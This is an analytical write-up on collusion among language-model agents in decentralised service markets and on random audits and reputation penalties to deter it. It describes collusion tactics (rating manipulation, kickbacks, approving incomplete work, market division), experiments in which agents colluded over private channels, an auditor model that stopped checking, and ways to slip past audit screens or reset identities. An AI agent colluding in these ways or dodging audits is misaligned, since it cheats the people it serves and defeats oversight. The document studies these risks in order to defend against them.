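# Audits and reputation against collusion among agents that choose and provide services

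## How agents choose services and how they collude

In a decentralised service market, software agents buy work from one another and no single company runs the market. An agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task for a person or firm and can hire and pay other programs to help. For example, an agent preparing a merger file may need forty contracts translated and find it cheaper to buy the translations from a specialist agent than to produce them itself. The agent that needs the job done is the requester, the agent that does it is the provider, and service selection is the requester's choice of provider. Collusion is coordination between two or more agents that benefits them at the expense of those the market exists to serve.

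Such markets already exist, though the sums are small. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 157 days of payments through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request in digital dollars. Between March and August 2026, 162,882 buyers made about 66 million payments to 50,390 providers. The payments totaled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent.

### The selection loop

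A requester first looks up providers in a registry, a public list where each entry describes a provider's service and gives an address for calling it. ERC-8004 is a standard for agent registries on blockchains. In an open market, anyone can add an entry and describe the service however they like.

The requester then ranks the candidates. Quality is harder to compare than price because the requester cannot inspect work that does not exist yet. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the choice as a trade-off among speed, cost and accuracy. The requester estimates each agent's chance of success and revises the estimate as results come in. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004) explain in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, a survey of older research on trust between programs, that the requester can base this estimate on its own past dealings with a provider or on reports from others. A requester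 that buys a service for the first time can rely only on those reports.

Next the requester assigns the job, receives the work, pays, and leaves a rating. (In x402 the payment authorisation travels with the request, so the requester commits its money before seeing the result.) The rating joins the provider's public record, which the next requester uses when ranking candidates. Ramchurn and colleagues note that requesters tend to choose a trusted agent and to pass over a distrusted one as long as they have a better option. A good score is therefore worth money to a provider even if it is undeserved.

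On an ordinary online marketplace, one operator sees the listings, payments and complaints, usually knows the legal name and bank account behind each seller, and can remove a seller. A decentralised market has no such operator. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes agents that come from different companies, serve users with different goals, and meet on a platform whose designer may have little control over what they pursue. Such a market still has public records. Registries show who claims to offer what, ratings show what somebody wrote about a provider, and payment records show which account paid which, but not whether the work was good. Someone can still publish a list of vetted providers, but Ramji and colleagues point out that such a list depends on one authority's judgement, and that new services appear faster than people can examine them.

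### Forms of collusion

Mutual praise is the simplest form of collusion. Two translation agents buy a trivial job from each other every day and give each other the highest rating every time. Both climb the ranking, and requesters who know neither agent get poor translations.

In joint smearing, providers collude to lower a rival's score. For example, three providers might each buy one job from a fourth, cheaper provider and falsely report that the work was unusable. How many colluders this takes depends on how the market computes its scores. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found that the built-in summary in ERC-8004 is a plain average and that the standard puts practically no limit on the size of a rating, so one extreme rating can ruin any agent's score. The most-rated agent in their data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about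 −155,000 would bring that mean to zero. If ratings had to lie between 0 and 100, lowering the same agent's mean to 90 would take about 170 zeros, which would require a group or one owner with many accounts.

A requester can hand a whole job to a broker, an agent that splits it up and passes the parts to providers. The broker may favor a provider that pays it for referrals. For example, it could send every translation to a partner that charges a fifth more than equally good rivals and gives the broker half of the difference. The translations may be fine, so no bad rating ever appears. Lopsided referrals are weak evidence of such a deal, though, because a model's built-in preference can produce them without any agreement. *DecisionBench* (2026), a test of how language models delegate parts of long tasks, compared how often each model handed work to models from its own vendor with the rate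 expected by chance. GPT-5.5 did so at 3.65 times the chance rate, though over only 52 delegations, Gemini-3-Flash at 1.48 times over 594, and Gemini-3.1-Pro at 0.70 times.

A requester and a provider can also collude against the requester's owner. For example, the provider delivers half of a security test, the requester accepts it as complete, and both collect their reward for a finished job. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) uses an experiment of this kind. One agent must base its verdict on its partner's complete raw log, but the log never arrives, and the agent can accept the work anyway. This kind of collusion is a problem for any rating system because the only two parties to the transaction agree that it went well.

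Finally, providers can divide the market so that each has part of it to itself. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two language-model firms repeatedly choose how much to sell of two products. Each firm could make one product at a cost of 40 and the other at 50. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the sole seller of one product and never went back to selling the other, although the firms could not communicate. *Institutional AI* (2026) rebuilt the same setting and reports that the firms divided the market in all ten runs with unequal costs. Staying out of each other's markets cost the firms money in the short run. With demand that falls to zero at a price of 100, a sole seller with a cost of 40 earns most at a price of 70, and a rival with a cost of 50 could still sell there at a profit. Lin and colleagues interpret this to mean that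 the firms stayed out because they expected retaliation. That interpretation needs some care, because a divided market is only an outcome, and *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on the firms' strategies, meaning how each would react if the other stopped cooperating.

### Why ratings cannot settle the matter

Ratings tell a requester little about collusion. Colluders write the ratings themselves when they praise each other, smear others or approve bad work. With steering and market division, the ratings can be honest and high because the work is good, and the harm comes from the price or the lack of an alternative.

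Requiring proof that a job took place would be of limited help against collusion. Such proof is rare at present. On the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues examined, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. But if a registry required a receipt with every rating, colluders could supply one, since they really do pay each other and the money stays within the group. Ramji and colleagues count the network fee as the only cost of a payment between two accounts with the same owner. A receipt also doesn't show whether the work, such as a translation, was any good, so someone still has to check the work itself.

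The word "agent" is also ambiguous, because in an open market it can mean either an identity or a controller. An identity is the account, key or registry entry to which a reputation belongs. A controller is the person, firm or program that runs one or more identities and keeps what they earn. The 162,882 buyers in the x402 data are paying accounts, and there may be far fewer controllers behind them. Registries can act only on identities. ERC-8004 forbids an agent's registered owner to rate that agent, but the rule applies to an account address, so the owner can fund a new wallet and rate the agent from it, as Xiong and colleagues point out. The problem is older than language models. In 2004, Ramchurn and colleagues described a seller that delivers shoddy goods, leaves once it is paid, and rejoins under another identity without penalty.

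*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes requiring every agent, including those created by other agents, to have an owner with a verified legal identity before it can enter the market. This is a demanding requirement for a market whose appeal is that anyone can join.

### Evidence that language-model agents collude

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, offer the most direct test of whether present-day agents would form such groups. They put language-model agents into teams with a common goal and observed how the agents behaved when two members had a private channel. The three settings are hospital scheduling, meeting planning and dividing up software tickets. In the ticket setting, each agent claims one task or none. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the tasks claimed and falls with duplicate claims and poor matches of skill to task. The agents talk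 for several rounds before they act.

The point of using such tasks is that a formula gives the reward for every combination of choices, so the researchers can work out what any agent would have earned by choosing differently. From this they compute regret. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have obtained by changing its own choice, with everyone else's held fixed, minus the reward it did obtain. A coalition is the pair or group that might be colluding, and the main measure compares its members with the rest of the team:

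coalition advantage = mean regret of the agents outside the coalition − mean regret of the agents inside it

If the two coalition members each missed out on 1 point and the others missed out on 4 on average, the coalition advantage is 3. For a second measure, a separate language model, GPT-5.4, scores the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

Nakamura and colleagues ran nineteen models under three conditions. In the control runs, all agents spoke on one public channel. In the "unprompted" runs, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, which the instructions introduced without suggesting that they collude. In the "prompted" runs, the instructions told the pair to maximise their joint reward. The table gives the share of models that moved toward collusion relative to the control runs.

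| Change from control | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Higher coalition advantage | 57.89% (11 of 19 models) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |
| Collusion score of the messages up by at least 1 point | 10.53% (2 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |

The prompted column shows that most models will collude when told to. The 57.89% is weaker evidence than it seems. If the private channel had no effect on what agents did, random variation alone would put about half of the models above zero, and 11 of 19 is close to half. Nakamura and colleagues tested the channel's effect by pooling the models and comparing matched runs. The private channel raised the score for collusive talk by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The average gain in coalition advantage was 0.31, but its interval of −0.52 to 1.19 is compatible with no gain.

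The agents reliably talked in a more collusive way, but the experiment cannot show that, on average, they acted on it. The paper calls plans without matching actions "collusion on paper". This also occurred under instruction. A pair of agents running Kimi-K2-Instruct gained no significant advantage even when they could choose their tasks before everyone else, which suggests that they failed to take better choices that were open to them. GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Over 50 matched runs, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30), but the researchers had picked this model for the larger test because its first result was high, and they call the finding exploratory.

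In the hospital setting, coalitions that included the agent in charge of moving shared supplies achieved their aims much more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments, whose choices were too limited to have much effect. A broker in a service market would have similar control over what others get.

None of these teams was a market. The agents earned no money and had no reputation to lose, each task ended after one round of choices, and most teams consisted of copies of one model. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, so the design cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication. The study does show that agents that were not told to collude may start to talk as if they were colluding once they have a private channel. The gap between what they plan and what they do may close as models get better at carrying out plans.

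Nakamura and colleagues also tested a countermeasure in which a monitoring model read the private messages of a pair instructed to collude and posted whatever it flagged on the public board. Over 40 matched runs with GPT-5.4-mini, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. Exposure worked there without any penalty, but the monitor could read the whole private channel, which nobody can do in an open market. Nobody can afford to examine every job either when the typical job costs a cent; Ramji and colleagues mention outside evaluators with minimum thresholds of around a dollar.

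A cheaper remedy is to audit a random sample of transactions, using better evidence than ratings provide, and lower the public score of any agent caught colluding so that it gets less work. Collusion becomes unprofitable once the expected loss exceeds the gain. But the lower score is attached to the agent's identity, and whoever controls the agent keeps the gain and may be able to restart it, or a copy of it, under a new name. This raises the question of whether the threat of an audit still deters collusion if agents can be restarted before any agent in the market has built a reputation worth keeping.

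## Random audits and the expected cost of being caught

An audit checks a finished transaction against evidence that the two parties do not control. The most direct method is to pay somebody else to repeat the job and compare the results. If the job was a translation, this would expose a bad one even if both parties had rated it highly. The auditor can also pose as a customer and send out a job whose right answer it already knows, such as a contract that a trusted translator has already translated. Or it can check the logs and payments connected to the job instead of the work itself.

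The detection power of an audit (d), the probability that auditing a collusive transaction exposes it, depends on the form of collusion, so no single value fits a whole market. The same auditor may catch nearly all bad work but almost no steering of jobs to a favored partner. For example, redoing a translation will not expose a broker that sends every job to a competent but overpriced partner; the auditor needs price comparisons or a record of the kickback. A planted job shows how a provider treats a stranger, but two agents that trade only with each other will never receive one. Logs help if they are complete and the colluders did not write them.

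Audits cost least when a computer can run the product. In an experiment in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a program and another writes a single test that should fail if the program has a bug. Running such a test takes a second at most. Few services are this easy to check. If an audit costs a dollar, checking one job in ten adds an average of ten cents to the cost of a one-cent job. An auditor with costs like these can check only a small share of jobs, so it matters how much deterrence so few audits can provide.

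### The deterrence condition

The standard answer comes from the economics of crime, in a 1968 essay reprinted in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. This can apply even to an agent that has no criminal motives and does not deliberate. Agarwal and colleagues call a behaviour "incentivized" when training makes it more likely, and a controller that keeps whichever version of its agent earns the most would likewise make profitable offences more likely.

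The calculation uses four quantities. The audit rate (a) is the probability that the auditor checks a given transaction. The chance of being caught (q) is the audit rate times the detection power (d), so q = a × d. The gain from collusion (g) is what one colluding agent earns from one collusive transaction beyond honest profit. The loss on being caught (L) is the present value of everything the agent's controller loses when the agent is exposed. In this remedy, most of that loss is future business that goes elsewhere once the agent's reputation falls.

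One act of collusion brings in g and costs L with probability q, so its average return is g − q × L. Collusion does not pay on average if

q × L ≥ g

An invented example shows the sizes involved. Suppose the auditor checks 10% of transactions and an audit exposes collusion 80% of the time, so that q = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If each collusive transaction earns an agent 2 units of money, the loss on being caught must be at least 2 / 0.08 = 25, or more than twelve times the gain. With the same gain and detection power, other audit rates give these figures:

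| Audit rate (a) | Chance of being caught (q) | Loss needed to deter (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.008 | 250 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 25 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 10 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 2.5 |

Agents that collude usually do so more than once. If each act carries an independent chance q of exposure, the chance of getting through n acts unnoticed is (1 − q)^n, and the chance of being caught at least once is

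1 − (1 − q)^n

In the example, the chance that a repeat colluder has been caught is 49% after eight acts, 53% after nine and 92% after thirty.

It is tempting to conclude that nobody would start down a road that almost certainly ends in exposure. But the colluder collects money along the way. On average it completes 1/q = 12.5 collusive transactions up to and including the one that exposes it, and these bring in 25. If it has less than 25 to lose, it still comes out ahead on average. (This leaves out discounting, which makes a distant punishment count for less.)

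The formula also depends on the acts being independent, which is doubtful. A detection power of 0.8 could mean that an audit has a 20% chance of missing any collusive job, or that the auditor's method always exposes four schemes out of five and never exposes the fifth. In the second case, the chance of catching a randomly chosen colluder within nine acts drops to 49%, and it cannot exceed 80% however long the collusion lasts. No penalty will deter a group that knows its scheme is the one the method never exposes, because q is 0 for that group.

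Audits also produce false alarms. Let f be the probability that an audit of an honest transaction wrongly reports collusion. Honest agents lose a × f × L per transaction on average, which makes honesty less attractive, so the condition becomes a × (d − f) × L ≥ g. Agarwal and colleagues derive the same correction for a judge whose verdicts are noisy. With f = 5%, the required loss in the example rises only from 25 to about 27. False alarms mostly harm honest agents. An honest agent that completes a hundred jobs has a 39% chance of at least one wrongful finding, so a market with heavy penalties would need a second check before imposing them.

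People who judge uncertain evidence may make that adjustment themselves. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014), participants acting as judges were less likely to punish a suspect when the fine was high and the evidence noisy. If human reviewers in a service market did the same, raising L would lower d, and q × L would grow by less than the increase in the penalty.

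### When the auditor can decide not to look

So far the audit rate has been fixed. In practice, an auditor has to carry out the audits and pay for them, and may stop if it finds nothing. The inspection game models this situation. An agent chooses whether to collude while the auditor chooses whether to check, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. Let k be the auditor's cost for one check and r its reward for each case it exposes.

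| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent colludes | agent gets g − d × L, auditor gets d × r − k | agent gets g, auditor gets 0 |
| Agent is honest | agent gets 0, auditor gets −k | agent gets 0, auditor gets 0 |

If the penalty and the reward are large enough to matter, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agent always colludes, the auditor gains by checking, but if the auditor always checks, the agent does better by being honest. Checking an agent that is always honest wastes money, and if the auditor never checks, the agent again gains by colluding. In the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone), the agent colludes at random and the auditor checks at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two choices.

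The agent is indifferent when a × d × L = g, so the audit rate settles at a = g / (d × L). The auditor is indifferent when its expected reward from a check equals the cost, or v × d × r = k, where v is the share of transactions that are collusive. This gives v = k / (d × r), which does not depend on the penalty L.

Suppose a check costs the auditor 1 and an exposed case earns it 5. With a penalty of L = 25, the audit rate is 10%, as before, and a quarter of transactions are collusive. If the penalty doubles to 50, collusion loses money at the old audit rate, so agents stop. The auditor then finds nothing and audits less. It can cut the audit rate to 5% before collusion becomes worthwhile again, and the violation rate then returns to 25%. The harsher penalty therefore reduces the auditor's work but not collusion. Cheaper audits or larger rewards for the auditor would reduce collusion, because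 they make checking worthwhile even when violations are rare. Each side's payoffs change only what the other side does, which Rauhut (2015) calls the "strategic incentive effect" in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*.

People do not behave quite as theory predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play a version of the game for 30 rounds. Half could steal from one another, and a theft gave the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. The other half could spend 5 points on an inspection, which earned them 10 if it uncovered a theft. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other, and the order varied. In theory, the higher penalty should have reduced inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%.

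Inspections fell under the higher penalty, though by less than predicted, and theft fell as well. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they do not reason strategically enough to cancel its effect. This gives some support for relying on penalties, but it may not carry over to software. An automated auditor that tracks how often its checks find wrongdoing could reduce them faster than a student in a laboratory does.

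The paradox disappears if the auditor can bind itself to a rate. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an auditor that announces its audit rates in advance and keeps to them, and proves that a larger penalty can then only help. The auditor can lower its rates in proportion, so that agents face the same expected penalty and behave as before, and keep the money it saves on audits. In the example, collusion makes up a quarter of transactions in the inspection game, but a binding rate slightly above 5% with a loss of 50 stops all of it. The promise is hard to keep, because an auditor that deters everyone has to go on paying for checks that find nothing. A market could have a program draw the sample and pay the auditor for every check, whatever the result, but the auditor would then have no financial reason to look carefully.

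### A language model as auditor

Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to two language models in training. A solver answers a question and may be tempted to give a persuasive wrong answer, and an auditor decides whether to challenge it. In equilibrium, the auditing rate equals the solver's temptation divided by the difference in reward between passing and failing an audit. A heavier penalty therefore reduces auditing but doesn't change the solver's error rate. They also fine the auditor for challenging a good answer, which makes it more cautious but increases misconduct. If a challenge subtracts 1 from the auditor's reward, a catch adds 5 and verdicts are always right, misconduct settles at 20%; a fine of 1 per false alarm raises it to 33%.

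The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model, as a solver and an auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor then wrote a test meant to break the program, or let it pass. The two models took turns training, and a separate controller program chose one of eight reward schemes for each round based on how well its earlier choices had worked. In the comparison runs, either the rewards stayed fixed or the solver trained alone.

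At the start, 61.9% of the solver's responses to held-out tasks were wrong programs. With adaptive rewards, this fell to 28.6%, while the comparison runs ended between 59.8% and 62.2%. Much of the improvement came from declining hard tasks. When the researchers forced the solver to answer the tasks it had declined, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% across all tasks, which suggests it chose fairly well which tasks to decline. On a second set of problems, the adaptive run again produced fewer wrong programs than the run with a fixed reward for correctness (56.75% of tasks against 84%), but it also solved fewer problems.

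In one of the runs with fixed rewards, partway through training, the auditor let programs pass without a test 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become common, so checking was no longer worthwhile. That fits the theory but is hard to reconcile with the held-out tasks, where about 60% of the solver's responses in this run were still wrong at the end. Perhaps the expected reward for a challenge was too low even with many errors to find. The run shows that a trained auditor can nearly stop testing while many errors remain. It does not test the paradox directly, because the study has only one training run per method and the researchers changed whole reward schemes instead of raising the penalty alone. The study also penalised bad code, not collusion.

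To guard against this, Agarwal and colleagues propose random review. The auditor screens every answer using few resources, and a judge that needs more resources examines all the answers the auditor flags plus a random share of the rest. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither the solver nor the auditor sees it. If the judge finds an error that the auditor let pass, both models can lose reward. An auditor can no longer hide the solver's mistakes by never flagging anything, but the penalty deters the solver only if it is large enough given the rate of review.

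### Choosing which transactions to audit

Random review combines two ways of sampling. A uniform sample gives every transaction the same chance of an audit, while a targeted sample favors those that look suspicious. Targeting can be far more efficient. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transactions are collusive and the auditor can check 100. A uniform sample gives the 10% audit rate from the example and requires a loss of 25. If a cheap screen flags 50 transactions, of which 25 are collusive, the auditor can check all 50 and draw its other 50 checks at random from the remaining 950. A collusive transaction then has a 53% chance of an audit, and a loss of about 5 is enough.

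This works only while colluders cannot tell what triggers the flag. If the screen flags pairs of agents that trade every day, colluders can trade through a third agent instead. An unflagged transaction has only a 5.3% chance of being audited, so deterring it takes a loss of about 48, nearly twice as much as under uniform sampling. Deterring colluders who understand the screen therefore depends on the random part of the sample.

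An auditor can avoid part of this problem by targeting audits according to what agents stand to gain, since a colluder cannot disguise that without giving up some of the gain. Das and colleagues show how to do this in a model of people applying for benefits or credit, which also suits a market where providers declare their own quality grade. Each agent has a true type and reports a type, which may be false. Higher reports bring higher payments. The auditor commits to an audit rate for each possible report, every audit reveals the truth, and an agent caught lying incurs a penalty. On average, a lie therefore earns the payment for that report minus the audit rate times the penalty.

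For example, suppose that basic, certified and expert translators earn 2, 5 and 10 per job, and that the penalty for claiming a false grade is 20. If the auditor checks 15% of certified claims, a basic translator who falsely claims to be certified can expect to earn 5 − 0.15 × 20 = 2, the same as for telling the truth. Checking slightly more than 15% of certified claims therefore removes the incentive to lie. For expert claims, the rate must be slightly more than 40%. The auditor doesn't need to check basic claims. A uniform rate for all claims would have to exceed 40%.

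When agents are indifferent, an audit plan can allow several equilibria, some mostly honest and some not. Das and colleagues also assume that the agents settle on the one that is worst for the auditor. In their example, two types receive payments of 1 and 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher type is 4, so lying and honesty are equally attractive at an audit rate of exactly one quarter. At that rate, the worst equilibrium gives the auditor a value of 0.25. A slightly higher rate makes honesty the only equilibrium and raises the value to nearly 1.875. There may be no exactly optimal plan, because the auditor can always do slightly better by moving closer to the threshold without reaching it. In the running example, a loss of exactly 25 leaves colluders indifferent, so a cautious designer would set the loss somewhat higher.

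The main result is that the auditor can nevertheless find a plan as close to the best as it likes, and can do so quickly. Under any plan, agents below some cut-off type all make the most profitable false claim, and those above it tell the truth. The auditor therefore needs to compare only one or two plans for each combination of cut-off and false claim, and the computing time grows with the square of the number of types. The best plan does not always eliminate lying. When most agents are of the highest type, it can be cheaper to let the rest claim to be that type too than to audit everybody.

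"Worst" here covers only bad equilibria, in which each agent still does what is best for itself and none pays another to lie or takes a loss for a partner. A group that shares its gains has more options, and an audit that exposes one member may expose the others too.

Agents also differ in how much they would lose if caught. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a firm that scores applicants on features that some of them can fake and that the firm can audit. A uniform audit rate deters the applicants with the most to lose but not those with the least. Deterring the next applicant may cost the firm more in audits than it is worth, so some remaining fraud doesn't prove that the audits are failing.

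Targeting audits becomes harder when agents can cheat in several ways. In the same model, an applicant that can fake either of two features is deterred only if the audits make faking each one unprofitable. Similarly, in a service market, a pair of translators might stop doing bad work because of the audits and turn to referral fees, which nobody checks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best use of a fixed audit budget is NP-hard when agents have many overlapping ways to cheat, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

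### Frequent audits or heavy penalties

The deterrence condition depends only on the product q × L, so a 10% audit rate with a loss of 25 deters agents as much as a 1% rate with a loss of 250. The second policy needs a tenth of the audits. Becker observed that raising the chance of conviction requires more spending on police and courts. An enforcer concerned only with cost would therefore choose rare audits and enormous penalties.

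Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show why the two policies can still differ in welfare, the total benefit to everyone involved, through their effect on honest agents. Suppose that 5% of audits of honest work raise a false alarm. Over 1,000 honest jobs, the 10% policy produces an average of five false alarms with penalties of 25 each, and the 1% policy produces an average of half a false alarm with a penalty of 250. The average total is 125 under either policy. If harm grew in proportion to the penalty, rare audits would still be the better choice because they cost less.

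Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the harm from a false accusation grows faster than the penalty. This seems reasonable for a small provider, which might recover from five losses of 25 but go out of business after one of 250. Under this assumption, a firm that does not bear the harm chooses the largest penalty it is allowed and audits as little as possible. A planner who counts the harm chooses a moderate penalty and audits more. In the version they solve exactly, where harm grows with the square of the penalty, the planner responds to a larger gain from cheating by auditing more often, while keeping the penalty the same. The planner audits only enough to make cheating unprofitable, because further audits can only hurt honest applicants.

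The model needs an upper limit on the penalty, since otherwise the firm could deter collusion by auditing almost nobody and ruining the few it caught. In an open market, the limit is what the controller would lose if one of its agents were exposed. In the running example, an agent with 10 to lose will collude unless the auditor checks at least 25% of jobs, and an agent with less than 2.5 to lose will collude even if the auditor checks them all.

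## Reputation as a punishment

A lower score harms an agent only if requesters respond by hiring it less often, paying it less, or not hiring it at all. A translator that drops from first to fifth place in a ranking loses all its work if requesters only ever call the top three, but it may lose none if the top four are fully booked and requesters move down the list.

Requesters also need a reason to react to an exposure. A recently exposed translator may now work honestly because it cannot risk another exposure. Reputation therefore punishes best where good substitutes are plentiful, since a requester with an equally good alternative loses nothing by switching. Even then, the requester may well stay if the exposed translator offers a discount, which weakens the punishment.

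### Signals of ability and sanctions for misconduct

Jurca and Faltings (2011), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, distinguish two roles of reputation. The first is to signal ability. Their example is a web service that runs the same program for every customer. Some services have better hardware or algorithms, and past reports help new customers find them. The second role is to act as a sanction. Their example is a barber, who decides with each customer how much care to take. Customers pay either way, so he gains by rushing unless complaints reduce his later business.

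Deterring collusion requires reputation to work as a punishment, because collusion is a choice and an agent that colludes can usually do honest work too. Punishing collusion and estimating ability also call for different scores. A score that estimates ability should average over a long record, so that one bad job in a thousand hardly matters. But under such an average, an agent with a thousand good jobs can collude once with almost no damage to its reputation.

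A system can combine audits with reputation without using reputation as a punishment. *Reputation-based Mechanisms for Evolutionary Master-Worker Computing* (Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2013) models a "master" that sends the same task to several workers over the internet, as volunteer projects such as SETI@home do. With some probability, the master audits the answers by doing the task itself. Otherwise it accepts the answer whose supporters have the highest total reputation. After each audit, the master updates the workers' reputations, and it audits more often if the cheaters it found hold a large share of the total reputation.

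The workers in this model do not know that reputations exist, and their pay does not depend on reputation, so a low reputation cannot deter them from cheating. Selfish workers adjust their behavior to what they earn, and they become honest because a wrong answer earns nothing when the master audits. In simulations with nine selfish workers, two of the three reputation formulas made little difference compared with no reputation. Reputation helped when most workers were malicious and always cheated. Without it, the master had to audit every round in those cases. With a formula that halves a worker's score at each failed audit and never lets it recover, the audit rate fell to its minimum of 1%, even with eight malicious workers and one selfish one.

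In a later model, from *Internet Computing* (2016), the master picks the most reputable workers from a pool, so a worker with a low score does lose work. But the formal results cover pools without selfish workers. They address how well a master can find reliable workers, but not whether the threat of losing work would keep a selfish worker honest.

### What a reputation is worth

The size of the threat depends on how much future profit an agent has to lose. Suppose that an agent does one job per period, that requesters never again hire an agent after an audit exposes it, and that its controller cannot replace the identity. The agent then loses the next period's profit, which is worth δ per unit today, the profit of the period after that, which is worth δ², and so on. The sum is

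L = (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) × profit per period = δ / (1 − δ) × profit per period

In the running example, let the honest profit be 1 per period and the discount factor 0.98. Then L = 0.98 / 0.02 = 49. With a 0.08 chance of being caught, one act of collusion brings in 2 but costs 0.08 × 49 = 3.92 on average, so it is unprofitable. Colluding at every opportunity until an audit ends it earns 3 per period while it lasts and has a present value of about 30, compared with 50 for staying honest.

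The loss of 49 is well above the minimum of 25 that the example needs, but it depends heavily on the discount factor. Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, points out that this factor can also represent the chance that business continues. If the agent has a 4% chance each period of leaving the market for unrelated reasons, δ falls to 0.98 × 0.96 ≈ 0.94, the loss falls to about 16, and collusion becomes profitable.

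The deterrent depends just as much on profit. At δ = 0.98, an agent that earns less than 0.51 per period from honest work has less than 25 to lose, so competition that pushes honest profits toward zero removes the deterrent. Similarly, in Dellarocas's model, reputation produces honest effort only if buyers value good work highly enough relative to its cost to the seller.

### Severity, duration and recovery

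Exclusion does not have to be permanent. If requesters avoid an exposed agent for T periods and then treat it as before, the loss is

L = δ × (1 − δ^T) / (1 − δ) × profit per period

| Length of exclusion | Loss on being caught (L) | Expected loss per collusive act (q × L) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 periods | 9.0 | 0.72 |
| 25 periods | 19.4 | 1.55 |
| 36 periods | 25.3 | 2.03 |
| 100 periods | 42.5 | 3.40 |
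| Permanent | 49 | 3.92 |

A suspension of 36 periods is enough to make a gain of 2 unprofitable. A milder but longer penalty can have the same effect, because an agent that permanently loses slightly more than 51% of its work also loses just over 25.

Many rating systems let a score recover gradually. Suppose that an exposed agent's score drops to zero, then regains a fixed share of the missing score each period, and that the agent's work is proportional to its score. If the share is 10%, the total loss is only 8.3. To keep the loss above 25, the share has to be slightly below 2%. At that rate, the agent needs about 35 periods to regain half of its business.

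Forgiving the first offence can encourage collusion. Suppose the first finding carries no penalty and the second brings permanent exclusion. An agent can then collude freely until its first finding, earning an average of 25 before discounting. After that, it becomes honest because another finding would exclude it. If warnings expire, it can start colluding again. A small penalty for the first offence would avoid part of this problem, but the deterrence condition still applies to each offence separately.

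Dellarocas analyses how long a bad rating should count. In his model, buyers see how many of the N ratings on a seller's record are bad and then bid for the seller's next item. Each new rating replaces a randomly chosen old one, so a bad rating stays on the record for N transactions on average. The seller decides whether to make an effort after being paid. In the best equilibrium, a seller with a clean record always makes an effort, and each bad rating makes the seller somewhat less likely to do so. Buyers therefore bid less because they expect a lower chance of getting a good item, not because they feel a duty to punish the seller.

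In his example, a longer rating record spreads the same loss over more transactions. Effort costs the seller 1, and a good item is worth 1.5 to buyers. An item made with effort is bad 10% of the time, and one made without effort is always bad. If buyers see only the latest rating, a bad one cuts the price from 1.35 to 0.24 for one transaction. If they see thirty ratings, each bad one cuts the price by only 0.04, but for thirty transactions on average. In both cases, a bad rating costs the seller about 1.11 in total. This is just enough to deter the seller from skipping the effort, which would save 1 but raise the chance of a bad rating by 90 percentage points.

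A longer record therefore spreads the same punishment over more time, and Dellarocas proves that it does not raise a seller's highest attainable profit. Publishing the seller's entire history would not help either. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, the later journal article, shows that these results also hold approximately when several sellers compete for many buyers.

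Most jobs in an audited market produce no finding, so the scoring rule also has to specify how a job without one affects a score. Dellarocas finds it best to count a missing rating as a good one, but the penalty for each bad rating then has to be larger. If only a tenth of bad results led to a rating, the penalty would have to be ten times as large, and honest sellers would need higher profit margins for the threat of it to work.

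### When honest agents lose their reputation

Every penalty also falls on some honest agents. Suppose that 0.5% of audits of honest work wrongly report collusion. With audits on 10% of jobs and permanent exclusion, an honest provider loses 0.1 × 0.005 × 49 ≈ 0.025 per period on average, or about 2.5% of its profit. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would lose about a fifth of its profit, rather than the quarter that simple multiplication gives, because an agent can be permanently excluded only once. The 36-period suspension roughly halves these losses and still deters collusion if errors are rare.

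The loss can be much larger when honest work often goes wrong. In Dellarocas's illustration, a seller that could commit to making an effort every time would earn 0.35 per transaction, but bad ratings from unavoidable failures reduce this by 0.11, nearly a third. No way of publishing or summarising the same ratings can avoid this loss, because buyers cannot distinguish bad luck from cheating and have to punish both.

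In *Effective Usage of Computational Trust Models in Rational Environments*, Vu and Aberer (2008) ask how accurate the judgement behind a penalty has to be. In their model, a buyer runs a trust model, a program that estimates whether a seller's latest rating is reliable. If the program judges a bad rating reliable or a good one unreliable, the buyer publishes a finding that the seller cheated. A seller with enough of these findings goes on a permanent blacklist.

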